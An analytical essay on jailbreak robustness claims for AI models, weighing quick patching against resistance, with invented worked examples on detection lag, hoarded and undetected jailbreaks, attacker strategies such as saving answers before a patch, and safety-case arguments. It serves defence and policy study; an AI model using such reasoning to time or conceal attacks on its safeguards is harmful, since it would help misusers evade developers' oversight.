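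Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports and pass them to every affected developer. It would also publish the number and severity of the reports and how long each developer took to fix the jailbreaks. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities in a similar way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

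## What quick fixes can support in a claim about robustness over time

Developers make resistance claims and response claims about robustness, and a record of quick fixes mostly supports only the response claims. In a resistance claim, a developer says that attackers of a certain kind can't get past its safeguards. In a response claim, it accepts that some attackers will, but says that it finds and fixes each jailbreak before anyone uses it to do serious harm.

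The bookshop would make a resistance claim by saying that no customer could get its assistant to reveal an ending in an afternoon. It would make a response claim by saying that a few customers succeed each month, but staff notice and patch the assistant before enough endings leak to hurt sales.

One working universal jailbreak can refute a resistance claim, but it refutes a response claim only if the time between its first use and the developer's fix is long enough for someone to do serious harm. A developer that fixed 24 jailbreaks in a year has some evidence for a response claim, but somebody also got through 24 times. The fixes support a resistance claim only if they make the next jailbreak harder to find, and the developer would have to show that separately, for example by measuring how much effort it takes to break the model before and after the fixes.

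Anthropic combined the two claims when it defended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It said no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which is a resistance claim limited to those testers and that date. It also said somebody would probably find one eventually and that it relied on monitoring to detect and shut down successful attacks. Part of its dispute with the US government was about which claim the model had to meet. Anthropic had never claimed perfect resistance, which a single narrow jailbreak would refute.

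Davies, of the AI Security Institute, expects developers to rely more on responding to jailbreaks. In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, he says that preventing them forever is probably too hard, and that it looks more tractable to notice when someone has found one and train the model against it.

### What has to be true for quick fixes to limit harm

A response claim depends on four premises: the developer detects most jailbreaks, it fixes them quickly, each fix also covers variants, and serious harm requires sustained access to the model. Peng and colleagues discuss similar conditions for rapid response. They note that developers can influence several of these conditions but have much less influence over how attackers would cause harm.

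Detection is the premise with the least evidence behind it. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to work best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use strategies like those of malicious users, because the developer can then learn about malicious strategies from well-meaning users' reports. Public reporting programmes help with this. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute warn that sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work, and that developers need good basic security before starting such a programme.

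Some attackers will never report their jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and they write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. The developer can learn of such use only from its own monitoring or an outside investigation. Peng and colleagues mention that attackers may try a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, before using it on a dangerous request, which might help the developer notice it. It is unclear how often attackers do this, and those with a method that already works have little reason to.

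The evidence for quick fixes is better. Sangfor builds a patch in 16 to 24 hours, and Anthropic can retrain a classifier in under an hour, though testing and deployment take longer. Peng and colleagues say that speed depends on already having clear procedures and automated systems, and that future attacks may be harder to fix than the ones they tested. Some attacks require a redesign, so a developer can't assume that every fix can be made in a day.

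Evidence on whether fixes cover variants is mixed. Patched guards block most close variants, miss many attacks from unfamiliar families, and do much worse against attackers who adapt. A response claim can still hold despite some of these failures, because the developer can find and fix the variants too, but each extra round gives attackers more time.

Peng and colleagues ask whether an attacker would need a long series of exchanges with the jailbroken model or could do damage after only a few. The answer depends on the harm. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need help repeatedly over weeks or months, so fixing the jailbreak partway through could stop the project. But if a single answer contains a working attack on widely used software, the attacker can copy it and still use it after the jailbreak is fixed.

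For such harms, the first three premises hardly matter. Even if a developer detected every jailbreak within an hour and fixed it within another, the attacker would still have the answer. The developer would have to make a resistance claim instead, or keep the capability away from the public.

### How often at least one jailbreak is open

A small calculation shows how the first three premises interact. All the numbers in it are invented.

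Suppose people find two new jailbreaks every 30 days. The developer takes an average of five days to learn of each one and one more day to fix it, so each is open for six days on average. The average number open at any time is 2 × 6 / 30 = 0.4. If new jailbreaks appear at random, independently of one another, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 33%, which is about 120 days a year.

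More generally, the average number open is

*N* = *r*(*L* + *F*) / (1 − *q*),

where *r* is the number of new jailbreaks per day, *L* is the detection lag, *F* is the time to fix, and *q* is the share of fixes that leave a working variant, which the developer then has to find and fix in the same way. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − *e*^(−*N*). If half of all fixes leave a variant, half of the fixes for those variants leave another, and so on. The average number of rounds is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which adds up to 2, so *N* doubles.

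| Case (invented numbers) | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 5-day lag, 1 day to fix | 0.40 | 33% |
| Time to fix halved | 0.37 | 31% |
| Instant fixes | 0.33 | 28% |
| Detection lag halved | 0.23 | 21% |
| Half of all fixes leave a variant | 0.80 | 55% |

In this example, a faster fix makes little difference. A developer that fixed every jailbreak as soon as it learned of it would still have at least one open 28% of the time, because five of the six days a jailbreak stays open pass before the developer learns of it. Halving that lag helps more than eliminating the time to fix, and fixes that miss variants are worse than slow fixes. The order could change with different numbers. If the lag were one day and the fix took five, faster fixing would matter most.

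The 33% is not a probability of harm, because most people who find a jailbreak have no dangerous plans, and six days may not be enough time for someone who does. Patching reduces the number of jailbreaks open at the end of the first year from 24 to an average of 0.4.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes that jailbreaks appear at a steady average rate. In practice, they probably cluster around a new release, when many people start testing the model at once. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) describes such a surge in ordinary software and notes that discoveries also cluster when somebody invents a new technique.

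Suppose that half of the year's 24 jailbreaks appear in the first month after release. The average number open in that month would be 2.4, and the chance that at least one is open would be about 91%. In the other eleven months it would be about 19%. The average over the year is lower than before, roughly 25%, but attackers will very likely have a working jailbreak in the first month. A developer that releases a new model every few months goes through this high-risk month several times a year.

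An attacker may also find a jailbreak and hoard it for later use. The developer has no record of it and the formula doesn't count it as open, although the attacker could use it at any time. The 33% applies to someone who looks for a working jailbreak at a random moment, not to an attacker who already holds one. Quick patching may encourage hoarding, since every use risks losing the jailbreak. But developers who change their safeguards often will sometimes break a hoarded jailbreak by accident.

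Undetected use has the largest effect. Suppose the developer learns of 90% of jailbreaks after five days, as before, but the other 10% stay in use for 90 days before anyone notices. The average jailbreak is now open for 14.5 days instead of 6, the average number open at once rises to 0.97, and the chance that at least one is open rises from 33% to 62%. The jailbreaks that go unnoticed for 90 days account for more than 60% of the total time that jailbreaks are open. They also matter most to an attacker whose project takes weeks.

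The formula also assumes that staff can work on any number of jailbreaks at once. If they can handle only a few, a burst of new jailbreaks creates a queue, and fixes take longer just when the most jailbreaks are open.

### Why a developer's own record of fixes is biased

Published cases are a biased sample because companies choose what to publish. A developer's complete internal record is also biased, because it contains only the jailbreaks the developer found.

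Two companies could have identical records of fixing 24 jailbreaks in a year, all within a day, even if one found every jailbreak people used and the other missed another 48. If the second company's monitoring got worse, it would find fewer jailbreaks, and its record would seem to improve.

The record also understates the detection lag. In the example with the hidden tenth, the true average lag is 13.5 days. But after the first three months, the developer wouldn't have found any of the hidden jailbreaks, so its record would show an average of 5 days. A record always leaves out the jailbreaks that are still hidden when someone compiles it, and those tend to have the longest lags.

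A developer can correct for some of this by testing its own detection. Staff could use new jailbreaks on the live system without telling the monitoring team, then count how many the team catches and how long it takes. Catching 18 out of 20 would be direct evidence of good detection, although with so few trials the true rate could be from about 68% to 99%. Real attackers might also be harder to catch, because they may use jailbreaks the staff wouldn't think of.

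Another check estimates how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that monitoring finds 20 jailbreaks, outside bounty hunters find 15, and 10 are on both lists. The bounty hunters found half of what monitoring found. If they also found half of all jailbreaks, the total is about 30, and both groups missed about five. This works only if the groups search independently and every jailbreak is equally easy to find. In practice, some are easier to find than others, so both groups will tend to find the same ones. The estimate will therefore usually be too low, but it is still better than assuming that the total is 25.

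### The same question about ordinary software

Security researchers have argued since at least 2004 about whether fixing flaws leaves fewer for attackers to find. The debate began with *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, in which Rescorla, a consultant, analysed a public database of software flaws that attackers can exploit. He examined four operating systems separately and found no clear decline in the rate at which people discovered flaws in any of them. He then analysed 1,391 flaws from many programs together, using a method he expected to exaggerate any decline. Even then, it took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws, and the data were also compatible with no decline at all.

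Rescorla went on to argue that publishing fixes might do more harm than good. A fix tells attackers where the flaw was, and many users install it months late. Publishing reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

*p*(*C*_private + *C*_public) > *C*_public,

where *p* is the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw anyway, *C*_private is the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know of it, and *C*_public is the cost of attacks after everyone does. If *C*_private is a tenth of *C*_public, *p* has to be above 91%. When flaws are so numerous that two people rarely find the same one, *p* is far lower than that.

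Whelan (2004), in *RE*, a reply on a security mailing list, objected by analogy that someone bailing water out of a leaking ship may see no drop in the water level, but would still be wrong to stop. The same applies to jailbreaks. In the invented example, people find two new ones every month however many the developer fixes, but the fixes keep the average number open at 0.4. So a response claim doesn't require the supply of jailbreaks to shrink, unless the developer also claims that its safeguards are getting harder to beat.

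Later studies with better data did find a slow decline. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, traced 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports about the oldest code was falling, but the median flaw in that code had survived for at least 2.6 years. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure with time, although today's developers didn't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones.

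### What carries over to AI models

The finding that old code slowly improves is hard to apply to AI models because companies replace them so often. At least 61% of the lines in the last OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed in 7.5 years, and 62% of the reported flaws dated from before the study began. Anthropic released the successor to Fable 5 after about three months. If half of a model's jailbreaks were gone after 2.6 years, as with OpenBSD's flaws, about 6% would be gone after three months. Jailbreaks may well run out faster, since a good patch can block a whole family of jailbreaks and automated searches can run continuously, but a developer would need its own evidence for that.

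The statistical models behind such estimates also assume that the software changes only through repairs, as Ozment points out, and that researchers adjust for search effort. Neither condition holds for AI products. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in July and again in August, and the number of people trying to break a model rises and falls with publicity. Even for OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter couldn't adjust for effort, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill.

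Some protection passes from one model to the next. Developers keep their classifiers' training data and their collections of known attacks, and they can test whether each old jailbreak still fails on the new model. 0DIN found that fewer known jailbreaks work on newer Claude models, which suggests that this protection can last, but its counts don't measure how easily people find new jailbreaks. Each new jailbreak is also more dangerous on a more capable model, so the same number of unpatched jailbreaks can mean more risk.

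Rescorla's argument about cost mostly supports patching when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can fix the model for every user at once without explaining what it fixed. Rescorla wrote that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive, and that the balance could change if developers could fix flaws without revealing them. His objection still applies to models that people have downloaded, and to jailbreaks that also work on other companies' products, as Skeleton Key did.

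Ozment also measured how often two people find the same flaw. Of 182 flaws that Microsoft credited to outside finders between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders. That rate is probably too low, because it covers only the time while Microsoft was preparing a fix, and Microsoft may not have credited every finder. The rate matters for jailbreaks because a well-meaning finder's report reveals an attacker's jailbreak only if both have found the same one. Jailbreak hunters may overlap more than this, since many of them recombine the same public techniques. A developer could measure the overlap by counting how many of its reports describe a jailbreak that someone else has already reported.

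### How published safety arguments use quick fixes

Engineers in fields such as defence write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the idea to AI misuse and describes two forms. A developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Once it is, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low.

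*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public example of the argument from safeguards. Several of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, and the example follows the steps in the institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer first states which attackers and which harm it is concerned with, then describes its safeguards, tests them and combines the evidence in an argument. The developer and its numbers are hypothetical.

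Clymer and colleagues limit the argument to novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer estimates the yearly risk from them as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success after time *t*. Comparing *R* with and without the model gives the risk that the model adds.

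Safeguards reduce the risk by using up attackers' time. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day and needs an extra time *E*(*r*) to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

*p*_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unsafeguarded(*r*/*Q*).

Suppose a novice using an unprotected model would have a 5% chance of success after 30 days and 90 requests. (These numbers are also invented.) If getting those 90 requests past the safeguards takes 40 more days, the novice reaches a 5% chance only after 70 days, and many novices would have given up by then.

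Quick fixes affect *E*(*r*) because a novice whose jailbreak stops working has to spend time finding another. The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. It pays bounties for them, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Professional testers and bounty hunters keep attacking the system after release, and the developer uses their results to update *E*(*r*). The testers measure how long it takes to beat safeguards that the developer is repairing as they work, so the estimate combines the safeguards' resistance to attack with the developer's response.

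Testers could make the patches look useless by finding one universal jailbreak and putting every request through it in an hour. In the example, the developer therefore also patches as soon as a tester gets three answers, reasoning that a novice couldn't use more than three in a day. This is the weakest step for a claim about quick fixes, because an attacker who expects the jailbreak to be patched tomorrow has good reason to ask everything today and save the answers. Later questions may depend on the results of earlier steps, which limits how much anyone can ask in advance, but the developer would have to show that three answers a day is realistic for the harm in question.

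Clymer and colleagues also suggest a way to test patching when jailbreaks are rare. The developer makes several edited versions of each jailbreak a tester finds and gives each version to a different tester. One discovery provides several measurements of how much use people get out of a jailbreak before patches block it.

The developer promises to bring the risk back down within a month of seeing it head towards the agreed limit, by improving the safeguards or, in extreme cases, restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and test it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The simulated risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to use the jailbreak. If the developer takes a month to respond, it has about two months to notice the problem. But the simulation assumes that every novice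 has the jailbreak, and one that widespread would be hard to miss for two months. If only one group had it, the developer might miss it for longer, though fewer people could do harm with it.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their example uses a simple model of risk with highly uncertain inputs. They write that this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave open the question of harms that happen faster than a developer can respond. Peng and colleagues described the same limit.

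The case also depends on the developer being willing to restrict access when fixes fail. The Fable 5 episode shows that a company can switch a model off within hours, but Anthropic was acting under a government order that it objected to. A company deciding for itself might well wait if it had paying customers and the evidence was uncertain. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release, which would at least show who has the authority to decide.

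### What a defensible claim states

A response claim is a prediction that the developer will keep finding and fixing jailbreaks in time. Other people can check it only if it is specific enough to be proven wrong. The example wording in this table is invented.

| Element | Example wording | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker class and harm | Novices with under $30,000 who need at least two weeks of help to do serious harm | Readers may apply the claim to state agencies, or to harms that take one answer |
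| Date and version | This model with its safeguards as of 1 March | Readers may apply old tests to a changed system |
| Response times | Staff learn of 90% of jailbreaks within 5 days of first use, fix severe ones within a day, and restrict access if one is still open after 7 days | A fast time to fix can hide a long detection lag |
| Monitoring evidence | Monitors caught 18 of 20 planted jailbreaks | Nobody can tell few jailbreaks from poor detection |
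| Expiry | The claim lapses on 1 April unless new tests support it | The claim outlives its evidence |
| Voiding events | Any of a listed set of events ends the claim early | The developer can keep repeating a claim that it knows is out of date |

Response times should run from first use to the fix, and the developer should report how long the slowest cases took as well as the average. In the example with the hidden tenth, nine out of ten jailbreaks are fixed within six days, but nearly all the danger from long projects comes from the other one. The deadline the developer commits to also has to fit how long the harm takes to carry out with the model's help. Seven days would be reasonable for a harm that takes two weeks of help but far too long for one that takes an afternoon.

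The claim's expiry date should depend on the evidence. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer's tests support an estimate of the risk one month ahead, so the claim would lapse after a month without new results. Developers could set a longer period for a model that they rarely change or that few people attack, but they would have to justify it.

Several events should end the claim early. One is the release of a new model or a major change to the safeguards, since the tests were not run on the system now in use. Others include someone publishing a universal jailbreak that the developer can't fix within the promised time, and the discovery that a jailbreak had been in use for much longer than the claimed lag. A cut in monitoring should also end the claim. For example, a claim that relied on searching stored conversations would no longer hold for the Fable 5.1 customers whose data Anthropic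 doesn't keep, even if the model and its classifiers hadn't changed.
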